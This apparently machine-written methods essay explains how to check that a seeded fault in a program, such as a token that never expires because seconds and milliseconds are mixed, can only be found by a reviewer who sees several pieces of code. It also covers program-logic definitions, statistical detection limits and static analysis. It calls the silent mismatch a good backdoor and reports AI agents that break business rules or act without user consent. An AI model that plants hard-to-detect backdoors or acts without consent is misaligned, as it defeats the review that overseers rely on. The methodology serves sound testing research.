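# Verifying that a seeded fault needs cross-boundary context to detect

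## What the check is for, with a worked example

Fault seeding is the practice of planting known bugs in a program and counting how many of them someone finds. Gerald Weinberg described it in 1970 as a way to train programmers and keep them alert, and testers later used the share of planted bugs they had missed to estimate how many real ones remained. Nobody has a full list of the real bugs in a large codebase, so nobody can say what fraction of them a reviewer found. The experimenter can calculate that fraction exactly for seeded faults, which are bugs or backdoors that the experimenter inserted and recorded.

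Software now does much of the seeding. In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs code by itself) plant bugs in six real Java projects. After each attempt, their system rebuilt the project, reran one of its existing tests, and kept the bug only if the test exposed it. This produced 1,300 cases for about $16,500. Such a filter shows that a fault is real, but not how much of the program a reader must see to notice it. The agent's prompt in fact asked for a localized bug.

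How much of a program a reviewer must see matters most when the program is reviewed in parts. In decomposed review, someone splits the code into pieces, a separate reviewer (or the same model in a fresh session) looks at each piece, and the findings are combined. This is practical because a large codebase fits neither in a person's head nor in the amount of text a language model can use well at one time, and because reviewers have more to read than they used to. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. The load per reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code changes than human review did.

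Some faults consist of a disagreement between two pieces of a program, so reviewers who each see only one side may all approve. To test whether splitting a program hides such faults from reviewers, an experimenter can seed faults into it, have one group review it whole and another review it split, and compare how many faults each group finds. A lower count in the split group supports the conclusion that splitting hides these faults only if a reviewer cannot find them from one piece, which is easy to assume but hard to establish.

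### A token that never expires

In this example, a web service gives people a token when they log in. One file creates the token and writes its expiry time into it.

```python
# issue.py
def issue_token(user_id):
    now = int(time.time() * 1000)
    return sign({"user": user_id, "expires_at": now + 3_600_000})
```

Another file decides whether a token is still good.

```python
# verify.py
def still_valid(expires_at):
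    return time.time() < expires_at

def accept(token):
    return still_valid(open_signed(token)["expires_at"])
```

Python's `time.time()` returns the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The first file multiplies that by 1,000 and adds 3,600,000, which is one hour in milliseconds, to get the token's expiry. The second file compares the stored expiry with the current time in seconds. In early 2027, the current time will be about 1.8 billion seconds and a new token's expiry will be about 1.8 trillion, so the comparison will stay true until roughly the year 59,000, and anyone who steals the token can use it until then.

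Each file is correct by its own convention. Milliseconds and seconds are both common units for storing time, and either file would work with a partner that used the same unit. The fault is at the boundary, where the two files meet. A boundary can be a function call, an import or, as here, a shared data format with the field `expires_at`.

| | `verify.py` works in seconds | `verify.py` works in milliseconds |
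|---|---|---|
| `issue.py` writes seconds | works | every token looks expired |
| `issue.py` writes milliseconds | tokens never expire | works |

The two working combinations are clean twins of the faulty program, meaning correct versions that differ from it as little as possible. The experimenter needs them because a reviewer who complains about time units in every program will score perfectly on the faulty ones. A hit is evidence that the reviewer found the fault only if the same reviewer rarely complains about units in the twins.

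Both failures in the table have happened. In *JWTClaimsSet*, Berndsen reported a library that read seconds as milliseconds and so treated valid tokens as expired. The bug report *Expiration date in Milliseconds always passes date validation* describes the never-expiring case. Software from the vendor WSO2 wrote the tokens' expiry in milliseconds, and a library compared it with the current time in seconds. The library's maintainer declined to change anything, saying the defect was WSO2's.

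The maintainer could say so because these were JSON Web Tokens, a public format. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) defines the expiry field, `exp`, as a number of seconds since 1970. A reviewer who knows the standard can therefore detect the fault from the issuing file alone. For the running example to require both the issuing and verifying files, the token must use a private format with no published unit for the expiry time. An experimenter who named the field `exp` and used a standard token library would have accidentally made the fault detectable from one file.

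There are smaller ways to spoil it. Here is a leaky variant of the second file, with one name changed.

```python
# verify.py, leaky variant
def still_valid(expires_at_ms):
    return time.time() < expires_at_ms
```

The program behaves exactly as before, and a tool that only traces how values move through the code will treat the two versions alike. But a reader who knows that `time.time()` returns seconds can now see the problem in one line, without looking at `issue.py`. The suffix `_ms` is a local cue, which means anything inside one piece that lets a reviewer suspect the fault without seeing the others. A comment or a telltale constant could also be a local cue.

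The leak also complicates the choice of twin. Suppose the experimenter repairs the leaky program by switching `issue.py` to seconds. `verify.py` is unchanged, though its parameter name is now false, so people who read only that file will flag the clean program as often as the faulty one. The experimenter may then wrongly conclude that the file contains no clue to the fault. Repairing `verify.py` instead, so that it compares milliseconds with milliseconds, would expose the leak.

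A cue can spoil an experiment on splitting without proving that a fault exists. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, discuss a function that divides by one of its parameters, `num_splits`, without first ruling out zero. Whether the program can really crash there depends on the function's callers, so the function alone can't settle it. They call such faults context-dependent, and all 151 vulnerable functions that they labelled were of this kind. Yet a reviewer who flags every unguarded division will get this one right without knowing anything about the callers. So in an experiment on splitting, one piece alone should leave the question undecided and also give no particular reason for suspicion.

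### What the reviewer really sees

So far each piece has been a file, but in practice a reviewer seldom gets a file alone, and the extra material can be enough to reveal the fault. Suppose the reviewer of `verify.py` also receives a one-line summary of every other module, and the line for `issue.py` mentions "expiry in Unix milliseconds". That reviewer can now detect the original, non-leaky fault from the material provided. A piece therefore has to mean everything the decomposed reviewer sees, including signatures, summaries and documentation, regardless of file boundaries.

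*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) gives two small demonstrations. A small language model looked for 11 planted backdoors in about 500 lines of Python, one function at a time, and Winninger varied the context supplied with each function. One backdoor scrambled a table of answer probabilities, so that answer A received D's probability. The model caught it only when the prompt also included the definition of the data type the function filled in; without that definition, the swap looked intentional. Another backdoor added up scores in a way that assumed, without saying so, that they arrived sorted by category. The model caught it only in the version where the module's documentation stated that order must not matter, although the function's body was the same in both versions.

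The experiment tested one model on two faults, and Winninger calls it preliminary. It also shows how easily the definition of a piece becomes inconsistent. In one description of the barest condition in the appendix, the model receives only the function's source. In another, it also receives the project's README and architecture notes, which state the rule about order. If the first description is right, the model lacked the information. If the second is right, the model had it but failed to use it, and the miss has little to do with missing context.

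The line is even less clear in larger systems. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) split 20 repositories into 740 small sets of files and gave each set to a separate agent session. Every session received its target files in full, a description of the project, an excerpt from the map of which function calls which, and short snippets of callers and callees. It could also open any other file in the repository. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but it narrows what each session focuses on without limiting what it can read. The snippets would not have helped with the token, because `issue.py` and `verify.py` never call each other and are connected only through the data.

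### Two ways to draw the wrong conclusion

Suppose an experimenter skips the check and just compares the two arms, whole and split. In this invented example, 70 of 100 seeded faults are locally detectable, and reviewers in both arms find 70% of those. The other 30 need cross-boundary context. Reviewers who see the whole program find 60% of them, and reviewers who see single pieces find 10%.

| Invented numbers | Faults | Found, whole arm | Found, split arm | Drop |
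|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally detectable | 70 | 49 | 49 | 0 points |
| Needs context | 30 | 18 | 3 | 50 points |
| All faults | 100 | 67 | 52 | 15 points |

The experimenter sees only the bottom row and reports that splitting lowers detection by 15 percentage points, a drop many teams would accept. For the faults that the experiment was about, detection falls by 50 points, and the reviewers have lost most of their ability to find them. The 70 local faults dilute the effect, because the measured drop is the drop for faults that need context multiplied by their share of the total (0.3 × 50 = 15). It therefore depends on the recipe as much as on the reviewers. With 10 such faults in the hundred it would have been 5 points, and with 60 it would have been 30. Nobody can work back from the 15 to the 50 without knowing which faults need context.

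Dilution also weakens the evidence, so the experimenter would have learned more from the 30 faults alone than from all 100. Standard error measures how much a difference like this typically varies by chance. If we treat the finds as independent, the 15-point drop over all 100 faults is about 2.2 times its standard error, while the 50-point drop on the 30 faults is about 4.8 times its standard error.

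The second mistake is misattribution, and it can produce the same headline result. In this example, also invented, all 100 faults are locally detectable. The whole-program reviewers get an hour to divide among twenty files as they like, while the split reviewers get three minutes per file, the same total. Only the whole-program reviewers can find a fault that takes five minutes to work out. They find 67 faults and the split reviewers find 52. The experimenter attributes the difference to missing context, but it was caused by the time limit on each file.

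There is decent evidence that presentation, like time limits, can lead to this mistake. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five files with two seeded defects, one in the first file and one in the last. Two groups saw the same five files in different orders. One defect was a discount rule that skipped customers at membership level 2, although the comment above the function listed a 10% discount for them. A reader can catch it from that file alone. When the file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The gap is about 25 percentage points, even though no context was removed for either group.

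The order made no significant difference for the other defect, a missing `break` statement, so an experimenter cannot correct for presentation by subtracting a standard amount. Asking the reviewers would not help much either, since nearly three quarters of them thought position had not affected whether they found the discount bug.

Splitting a program can also make faults easier to find. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 code changes on GitHub in *Does Order Matter?* and found that each extra file in a change was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. Comments are a rough measure of attention and the data are observational, but the pattern suggests that people who review a whole program give each part less attention. Language models can behave similarly. In the experiments by Paina and colleagues, a single session over a whole repository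 recovered under 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Splitting the same repositories into small sets of files and supplying the extra material raised that roughly tenfold. With only a minimal prompt instead of that material, the split sessions still recovered more than 5%.

The difference was smaller among human reviewers. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers the same work either as one large change or as two smaller ones. The number of defects found did not differ detectably, but the developers with the smaller changes raised fewer false complaints and looked for context more often.

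A gain in attention can therefore cancel a loss of context. In the diluted example above, if closer reading of each piece had raised the split arm's finds among the 70 local faults from 49 to 64, both arms would have found 67 faults in total. The experimenter would have reported that splitting does no harm, despite the 50-point loss on cross-boundary faults.

Three checks can catch these errors. Single-piece review gives a reviewer only one piece, to see whether they still find the fault. Static analysis of locality examines the code without running it, to work out which pieces contain the statements and values that make the code faulty. The full-context control gives reviewers every piece the fault involves, because a fault that nobody finds even then can't be used to study the effects of splitting the code.

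## Definitions from program logic and statistics

Each of these checks depends on what "needs context" means, and the phrase can be defined in several ways. The strictest definition comes from program logic, which is used to prove what programs can and cannot do. The definition concerns a single function and the code that calls it.

### Manifest and latent bugs

Tools that analyse functions one at a time often find code that would fail on some inputs, and their designers have to decide which cases to report. *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes latent bugs, which occur only when the caller supplies certain inputs, from manifest bugs, which occur whatever the caller does. Its example of a latent bug is in `deref(x) { *x = 10; }`, which writes 10 to the memory address `x` and crashes if `x` is null, an address that points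 nowhere. Few programmers would blame `deref` for this, since it may rely on its callers to pass a real address. If another function, `foo`, always calls `deref` with null, `foo` has a manifest bug.

The formal version describes an error with a triple, written [p] C [er: q]. Here C is the code, p is a condition on the program's state before C runs, and q is a condition on the state in which C fails. The triple is valid if C can reach every failing state that satisfies q from some starting state that satisfies p. A valid triple describes a manifest error if and only if:

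```text
for every state s there is a state s′ such that
C, started in s, can fail in s′, and s′ satisfies q ∗ true
```

The "∗ true" allows for extra memory that q does not mention. The word "can" is needed because the same starting state may lead to several runs. Code that requests memory and writes to it without checking that the request succeeded has a manifest error, even though the request nearly always succeeds. `deref` has no manifest error, because no run fails when `x` is a real address.

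Le and colleagues use this definition to prove the True Positives Property. If a procedure in a complete program has a manifest error, then either the procedure is dead code, which no run from the program's `main` function can reach, or some run from `main` ends in an error. This is because a run that reaches the procedure arrives in some state, and by definition a failing run exists from every state.

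A manifest fault is therefore a poor choice for an experiment on splitting, since a reviewer can usually establish it without seeing any callers. But the definition concerns only callers and treats the functions that C calls as known. One manifest bug in an OpenSSL function could not be confirmed or ruled out from that function alone, because it depended on which of two memory-allocation functions with the same name the code called. A maintainer who had the wrong one in mind at first rejected the report.

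A latent bug doesn't always need context either. The code `free(x); *x = 2;` releases a piece of memory and then writes to it. The write fails if `x` was a valid address, and `free` fails if the program had already released it. Every run goes wrong, but neither error occurs from every starting state, so Le and colleagues count neither as manifest. They added a relaxed category so that their tool would report the faulty write. They also report latent memory leaks, because a leak is rarely the caller's fault.

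Zilberstein, Dreyer and Silva (2023), in *Outcome Logic*, wrote the definition more directly. In the triples above, p gives little information about what triggers the error. For example, [true] deref(x) [er: x = null] is a valid triple, because the crash is reachable from some starting state and every state satisfies "true". The bug is not manifest, although reading "true" as "whatever the caller does" would suggest that it is. The bug-finding triples of Outcome Logic work forwards, so ⟨p⟩ C ⟨er: q⟩ means that every starting state satisfying p has at least one run that ends in the error. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that an error is manifest exactly when ⟨true⟩ C ⟨er: q ∗ true⟩ holds.

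That triple is false for `deref`, but replacing "true" on the left with "x = null" makes it true. The left-hand condition is now enough to cause the bug, so for a latent bug it states what a reviewer would have to learn from the callers. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) gives rules for deriving such conditions by working backwards from the error.

### The completion test

These definitions fit the token example badly because `issue.py` never fails. It returns a token, and the harm comes later, in a file that it does not call. One definition that works for any boundary is that a piece is locally innocent if some correct program contains it unchanged. A program is correct if it meets its specification, which in the token example includes the rule that no token works for more than an hour.

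An experimenter can prove local innocence by producing such a program, and the clean twins are already programs of this kind. The twin that uses milliseconds throughout contains the faulty program's `issue.py`, and the twin that uses seconds throughout contains its `verify.py`. Both twins are needed because each establishes local innocence for only one file.

The correct program must also run the piece. Otherwise every piece would pass the test, since a correct program can contain any function it never calls. Under this condition, `free(x); *x = 2;` fails because no caller can use it safely, while `deref` passes because a caller can supply a valid address.

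*AgenTest* (2026), a study of AI agents that break business rules, applies a similar test to the database an agent leaves behind. A violation counts as visible only if no rule-abiding run could have produced the same final state. In about 60% of the runs with a bug, the violation was not visible. Many of these runs left the database unchanged. In others, the agent acted without the user's explicit consent, which can leave the same records as an approved action.

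The test's weakness for code review is that almost any piece passes it. A caller can nearly always check its inputs first, so a correct program exists, but a reviewer may still be right to suspect the piece. Das, Lahiri and colleagues (2015), in *Angelic Verification*, give an example that looks roughly like this:

```text
procedure Bar(x):
    if x is not null:  gs := 1
    else:              gs := 2
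    write 5 to address x
```

`Bar` is correct in any program that never passes it null. But its author wrote a branch for null and then used `x` regardless, so either the branch is pointless or the last line is a bug. Das and colleagues built a verifier that looks for an acceptable assumption about the missing code that would make the procedure correct, and warns only if it finds none. For `Bar`, it rejects the assumption that `x` is never null, because that would make the `else` branch unreachable, so it warns. It accepts the same assumption for a procedure that, like `deref`, just uses its input.

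An assumption can also be suspicious because it is contrived. Blackshear and Lahiri (2013), in *Almost-Correct Specifications*, discuss a function that allocates memory and then calls a second, unrelated function. If the second function returns true, the code uses the memory without checking whether allocation succeeded, but if it returns false, the code checks first. The unchecked use is safe only if allocation never fails when the unrelated function returns true. Blackshear and Lahiri treat the need for such a complicated assumption as a sign that the bug is probably real.

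Sometimes a piece of code can be part of a correct program only if the program uses little of what the piece offers. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library function that reads data in chunks but limits each request to the total size of the data rather than to what remains. A program that reads once is safe, but one that requests 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data reads 16 bytes past the end. The library passes the completion test but still has a bug, because callers may legitimately read more than once. A reviewer can find this bug from the library alone. But if a caller crashes because it reads before opening anything, the fault lies with the caller. Whether the library is faulty therefore depends on which callers count as legal, and a piece of code seldom includes a full list of them.

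| Code | Manifest bug? | Can a correct program run it? | Suspicious on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate memory, use it unchecked | yes | no | yes |
| `free(x); *x = 2;` | no | no | yes |
| `Bar` | no | yes | yes |
| `deref` | no | yes | hardly |
| `verify.py`, non-leaky version | no | yes | no |

Program logic can't fill in the last column by itself. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) observes that verifiers for incomplete programs still leave assumptions about the missing code to the user or to heuristics. A reviewer who suspects `Bar` is in effect judging that code like this is wrong more often than right. In a seeding experiment, the experimenter controls how often such code is wrong.

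### A limit on what any reviewer can do

Suppose an experimenter has a recipe for producing faulty programs and clean ones, and a reviewer sees one piece of each. Let F(x) be the share of faulty programs in which that piece has the exact content x, and let T(x) be the same share among the clean twins. The reviewer flags the seeded fault with probability d(x), which can depend on anything in the piece but on nothing outside it. Then:

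```text
hit rate         = Σ F(x) · d(x)
false-alarm rate = Σ T(x) · d(x)
difference       = Σ (F(x) − T(x)) · d(x)
```

Each d(x) lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore largest for a reviewer who always flags the contents that are more common among faulty programs and never flags the rest. That reviewer's score is the sum of F(x) − T(x) over all x for which it is positive. Because F and T each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones make up half of the total absolute difference:

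```text
hit rate − false-alarm rate  ≤  ½ Σ |F(x) − T(x)|
```

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if the piece has the same distribution in faulty and clean programs, and 1 if no content occurs in both. Equivalently, it is the largest difference, over all sets of possible contents, between how often the piece's content falls in the set in faulty programs and how often it does in clean ones.

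Statisticians call this result Le Cam's lemma. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states it, the smallest achievable sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate is 1 minus the distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) used the lemma in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to set an upper limit on how well any detector can tell machine-written text from human text. They also showed that a detector reaches this limit if it picks whichever source was more likely to produce the text.

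The derivation does not depend on the reviewer's skill, so the limit applies equally to a tired person, a language model, and someone who has memorised the experimenter's recipe.

### Seconds and milliseconds again

Each file in the token example can use seconds or milliseconds, which gives two clean programs and two faulty ones. Suppose the experimenter uses all four equally often, and each version of a file has the same text wherever it appears. Then half of the faulty programs and half of the clean ones have the millisecond `issue.py`, and the same is true of `verify.py`. The distance is 0 for either file alone, so nobody who sees only one file can have a hit rate above their false-alarm rate. The distance is 1 for the two files together because the pair determines whether the program is faulty.

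This crossed two-by-two design includes a mismatch that an experimenter might prefer to leave out. It makes every token look expired, so nobody can log in and the most basic test would expose the fault. The other mismatch produces tokens that never expire, which makes a better backdoor because it causes no visible failure.

But if the experimenter uses only the silent mismatch and keeps both twins in equal numbers, `issue.py` uses milliseconds in all the faulty programs and in half of the clean ones:

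```text
½ (|1 − ½| + |0 − ½|) = ½
```

The distance for `verify.py`, which now uses seconds in every faulty program, is also ½. A reviewer who understands nothing about tokens can catch all the faults, with a false-alarm rate of 50%, by flagging every version of `issue.py` that uses milliseconds.

Changing the mix of twins doesn't remove the leak. If a share p of the clean programs use seconds throughout, the distance is p for `issue.py` and 1 − p for `verify.py`. These add up to 1, so changing p only moves the leak from one file to the other. The remedy is to include the noisy mismatch as often as the silent one and count both in the results, because dropping the noisy cases during the analysis would bring the leak back.

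The leak matters even if nobody knows how the faults were seeded, because reviewers complain about some code more than other code whether or not it is faulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers complain about time units in 30% of the millisecond versions of `issue.py` and 4% of the second versions. In the crossed design, their hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 17%. If the experiment seeds only the silent mismatch, the hit rate is 30% and the false-alarm rate is still 17%. The experimenter might conclude from this 13-point gap that reviewers can find the fault from one file, when they only complain more often about milliseconds.

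A piece can have a distance of 0 and still look suspicious. The crossed design makes the two rates equal but doesn't make them low, so a leaky name like `expires_at_ms` can remain. An experimenter who wants pieces that look harmless has to check the false-alarm rate as well as the gap.

The limit also applies only to a single reviewer's verdicts, and decomposed review combines verdicts from several reviewers. Suppose one reviewer sees `issue.py`, another sees `verify.py`, and both flag any file that uses milliseconds. The experimenter counts a program as flagged if either reviewer flags it. In the crossed design, every faulty program contains exactly one millisecond file, so the pair flags them all. The pair also flags the half of the clean programs that use milliseconds in both files. Its hit rate is therefore 50 points above its false-alarm rate, although each reviewer alone has a gap of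 0 and neither has seen the other's file. With the milder flag rates from the previous example, 30% and 4% for both files, the gap would be about 3 points. An experimenter should therefore calculate each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate before combining their findings.

Small leaks can also build up. Chakraborty and colleagues show that as a detector receives more independent samples from the same source, the distance rises towards 1 unless the two distributions are identical. In a seeding experiment, this could happen if a reviewer knew that each batch of pieces came either entirely from faulty programs or entirely from clean ones. Mixing pieces from both kinds of program within each batch prevents this.

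### Minimal sufficient sets

The completion test also applies to sets of pieces. A set of pieces is sufficient to establish a fault if no correct program contains and runs all of them unchanged. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one piece makes a correct program possible. For the null-pointer crash, `foo` and `deref` form a minimal sufficient set, because `deref` is harmless if its caller never passes null, and `foo` would be harmless if `deref` checked for null.

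For the token, the obvious set of `issue.py` and `verify.py` is not strictly sufficient, because both files rely on functions defined elsewhere, `sign` and `open_signed`. If `open_signed` divided the expiry time by 1,000, the program would be correct. A function with that name would not be expected to do this, but the definition of sufficiency does not exclude it. The experimenter must either add the signing code to the set or state the assumption that signing and opening a token leave its contents unchanged.

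A fault can have more than one minimal sufficient set. If the project's README requires all stored times to be in seconds, the README and `issue.py` are sufficient without `verify.py`. The public standard for the `exp` field and `issue.py` are also sufficient without it.

A fault is context-dependent for a particular way of splitting the code if no reviewer receives a sufficient set. A fault that involves two files may not meet this definition, because one reviewer may receive both files, or one file and a summary that replaces the other. The experimenter therefore has to compare each reviewer's material with every minimal sufficient set.

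### Undetectable and undetected

If the distance is 0, no one who has only the piece can succeed, even with unlimited time or a future model. A failed attempt by today's reviewers rules out much less, because the inequality gives only a lower bound on the distance. Apart from sampling error, a 20-point gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate proves that the distance is at least 0.2, but a gap of 0 is compatible with any distance.

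Suppose a seeding script accidentally leaves an even number of characters in every faulty file and an odd number in every clean one. The distance is then 1. Human readers would almost certainly miss the pattern, but a few lines of code could separate the files perfectly.

In the crossed design, the experimenter knows the distance because they chose how often each version appears. Nobody can calculate the distance for files that an agent or a person has edited individually, because a hundred-line file has so many possible contents that a few hundred examples are far too few to compare the two distributions. Reviewers can show that such files leak, but reviewers' failures don't prove that the files are free of leaks.

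How much this matters depends on the claim. To test whether splitting hides faults from one particular model, an experimenter needs to show only that this model cannot find them from single pieces. A later model might find the same faults in the same files, and the experimenter would then have to repeat the check. To claim that no reader could tell faulty programs from clean ones using one piece alone, the experimenter has to construct the programs in a way that guarantees it.

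## Static analysis of where the evidence lies

An experimenter who edits real code by hand cannot calculate how much the faulty pieces differ from the clean ones, but static analysis can trace which pieces a fault passes through. It takes little enough computation to run on every seeded fault.

### Tracing a fault through the code

One statement has a data dependence on another if it uses a value that the other computed. It has a control dependence on another if the other decides whether it runs. Data flow is the route a value takes through the program. A program slice is the set of statements that could have affected a chosen value. A tool finds the slice by following dependences backwards from that value. It can also follow them forwards to find the statements that the value could affect. A call graph records which functions call which, and the tool uses it to continue a slice from one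 function into another.

Many tools keep this information in a code property graph, which Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced. The graph combines a program's syntax, the order in which its statements can run, and their dependences. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. One graph query can look for a user-controlled value, a missing or weak clean-up step, and a database call that receives the value. *LLMxCPG* (2025) builds and searches such graphs with Joern, an open-source tool.

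The statements behind a fault can be connected in different ways. In a code sample from *VulSPG* (2021), data dependences alone connect the statements behind a division by zero, while a function call, a control dependence and a data dependence connect those behind a memory bug.

For a seeded fault, the procedure has four steps:

1. Mark the lines that the seeding changed and the statement where the program first goes wrong.
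2. Compute the slice that joins them.
3. List the pieces that contain any part of the slice.
4. Run an analyser on each of those pieces alone and then on the whole program, and compare the warnings.

Even the token example causes problems at the second step. If the experimenter seeds the fault by switching `issue.py` to milliseconds, the failure appears in `verify.py`, where the program compares `expires_at` with the current time. A tool that traces backwards from that comparison reaches `open_signed(token)` and then the token, which arrives over the network. If it traces forwards from the seeded line, it reaches `sign` and then the token that the program sends to the user. The tool can't connect the two traces because the value leaves the program in between, so the experimenter has to declare that `open_signed` returns whatever `sign` received.

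Even when the links exist, a tool needs a way to determine where to stop following them. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) collected 19,858 callers, 187,170 callees and 132,633 global variables surrounding vulnerable functions in 883 repositories, and much of this context was irrelevant to the vulnerabilities. *BUGSCOPE* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to choose which dependences to follow and when to stop. In one example, a function declares a buffer of size 256 and passes it to a function in another file, which clears a range of size 257. For bugs like this, the tool starts at the memory access and works back through the callers until it reaches the function that declared the buffer.

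### Where developers patch and where programs fail

*On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same procedure to 769 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Its tool, VulTrigger, distinguishes the function that developers patched from the function where the vulnerability takes effect.

In one case, the developers patched `ff_dwt_decode` by adding a check for a count of zero. Without the check, `ff_dwt_decode` passes the count to `dwt_decode53`, which subtracts one and uses the result as an array index. A count of zero therefore makes `dwt_decode53` read outside the array.

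VulTrigger identifies the variables that the patch affects. It then computes a slice for each variable, going into called functions and back out to callers, and searches the slice for a statement that matches one of 19 failure patterns, such as an array access that uses the variable. An experimenter with a seeded fault can do the same, using the difference between the faulty program and its clean version as the patch.

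The patched and triggering functions differed in 24.3% of the vulnerabilities, and the path between them involved 2.8 functions on average. VulTrigger alone missed 58.2% of the cases that spanned functions, so at least two researchers checked each vulnerability by hand.

A cruder method, which checks only whether the patch changes more than one function, did far worse. It missed 90.9% of those cases, and only 7.8% of the vulnerabilities it selected were such cases. Experimenters should therefore not judge locality by how many files the seeding edit touched.

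The 24.3% also does not measure how many vulnerabilities need outside evidence. The unguarded division by `num_splits` would count as a single-function case because the division and the missing check are in the same function, even though only the callers determine whether `num_splits` can be zero. Whether evidence is outside also depends on where the boundary is drawn. `dwt_decode53` is private to its source file, so a reviewer who receives whole files gets both functions.

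The result also depends on where the researchers place the failure. A memory leak has no single failing statement, so Li and colleagues placed the failure at the end of the patched function, and as a result their data contain no leaks that span functions. The token fault raises the same problem. No statement crashes, so an experimenter could place the failure at the comparison, in `accept`, or wherever the program gives the thief access.

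Li and colleagues also tested five detectors, now mainly of historical interest. These small neural networks labelled one function at a time as vulnerable or not. The table shows how well they found the patched functions. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, and the gap is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Detector | F1, fault in one function | F1, fault spans functions | Gap, one function | Gap, spans functions |
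|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulBERTa | 60.3 | 53.4 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| LineVul | 60.2 | 56.1 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| Devign | 59.9 | 52.6 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| ReVeal | 60.9 | 55.3 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| VulCNN | 60.0 | 52.9 | −1.7 | 1.0 |

Li and colleagues concluded from the lower F1 scores that faults spanning functions are harder to detect. The gaps don't support this because they are close to zero in both groups, which means the detectors could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

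F1 also falls when vulnerable functions are rarer. Judging from the reported accuracies, about 48% of functions in the single-function test set were vulnerable, compared with 41% in the other set. A detector that flagged 80% of functions at random would score about 60 on the first set and 54 on the second, the same as the average of the five detectors. The difference in how common vulnerable functions were also accounts for most of the reported 18.7-point gap in F1 between triggering functions and patched ones, with triggering functions scoring lower. These scores are therefore poor evidence that function boundaries make faults harder to detect.

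### How Pulse-X combines summaries

Pulse-X is the analyser that Le and colleagues built around their distinction between latent and manifest bugs. It examines one function at a time but can find bugs that involve several, because it writes a summary of each function and reuses it wherever another function makes the call. In simplified form, one of their examples is:

```c
void set(int **y, int v) { **y = v; }

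void foo() {
    int **x = malloc(sizeof *x);   // assume this succeeds
    *x = NULL;
    set(x, 1);
}
```

Pulse-X analyses `set` before `foo`, because `foo` calls `set`. `set` reads an address stored at `y` and writes `v` to that address. Pulse-X starts with no assumptions about what `y` points to. When a step requires a condition that the current state does not guarantee, Pulse-X adds it to the function's starting conditions and continues. This produces five entries for `set`. The write succeeds in one, and the function crashes in the other four because one of the two addresses is null or no longer valid. Pulse-X reports none of these crashes, because each depends on the caller.

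At the call in `foo`, Pulse-X looks for entries that fit the current state. `x` is a valid address and the address stored there is null, so only one entry fits, and it ends in a crash. The crash doesn't depend on `foo`'s callers, so the bug is manifest and Pulse-X reports it.

Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on the OpenSSL encryption library and found the bug that a maintainer at first rejected. The function `ssl_excert_prepend` requests memory from `app_malloc` and immediately fills it with zeros. If `app_malloc` returns null, the program crashes. The maintainer objected that `app_malloc` stops the program when it cannot get memory.

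The `app_malloc` in `apps/lib/apps.c` stopped the program when allocation failed, so it never returned null. But Pulse-X's report included a trace of the files and lines on the path to the crash, and the trace led to a different `app_malloc`, in `test/testutil/apps_mem.c`, which did return null. The maintainer then accepted the report. Le and colleagues had proposed adding a check to `ssl_excert_prepend`, but the maintainer instead changed the second `app_malloc` to stop the program too. After that change, Pulse-X no longer reported the bug.

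The repaired program ran `ssl_excert_prepend` unchanged, so that function passes the completion test. The experimenter also needs to check which definition of `app_malloc` the build uses, because a slice that goes to the wrong one would list the wrong file and suggest that there is no bug.

Pulse-X reported 26 bugs in an old version of OpenSSL, 1.0.1h, and developers had since fixed 19 of them. It reported 30 in a beta of version 3.0.0. Le and colleagues thought 15 of these were real, 5 were possible and 10 were probably false. They submitted the 15, and the maintainers confirmed and fixed them all.

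### Comparing one piece with the whole

*Cross Translation Unit (CTU) Analysis*, a page in the documentation for the C and C++ compiler Clang, gives a nearly minimal example of the fourth step. In it, `main.cpp` divides 3 by the result of `foo()`, and `foo.cpp` defines `foo()` to return 0. Clang's built-in analyser normally examines one source file and its headers, so it cannot determine what `foo()` returns. When it is also given `foo.cpp`, it warns of a division by zero in `main.cpp`.

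The comparison has four possible outcomes:

| Each piece alone | Whole program | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|
| no warning | warning | this analyser needs information from more than one piece |
| warning | warning | one piece probably contains evidence of the fault |
| warning | no warning | the other pieces remove the reason for the warning |
| no warning | no warning | nothing about where the evidence lies |

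The experimenter should also run the analyser on the clean twins, as with any reviewer. Warnings on a single piece need particular care because the analyser has to make assumptions about the code in all the other pieces. Pulse-X reported a false memory leak in OpenSSL because it lacked the code of three library functions and wrongly assumed that a pointer led to local memory. But discarding every warning that involves missing code would be too strict, since 5 of the 15 confirmed bugs in OpenSSL 3.0.0 also involved unknown functions.

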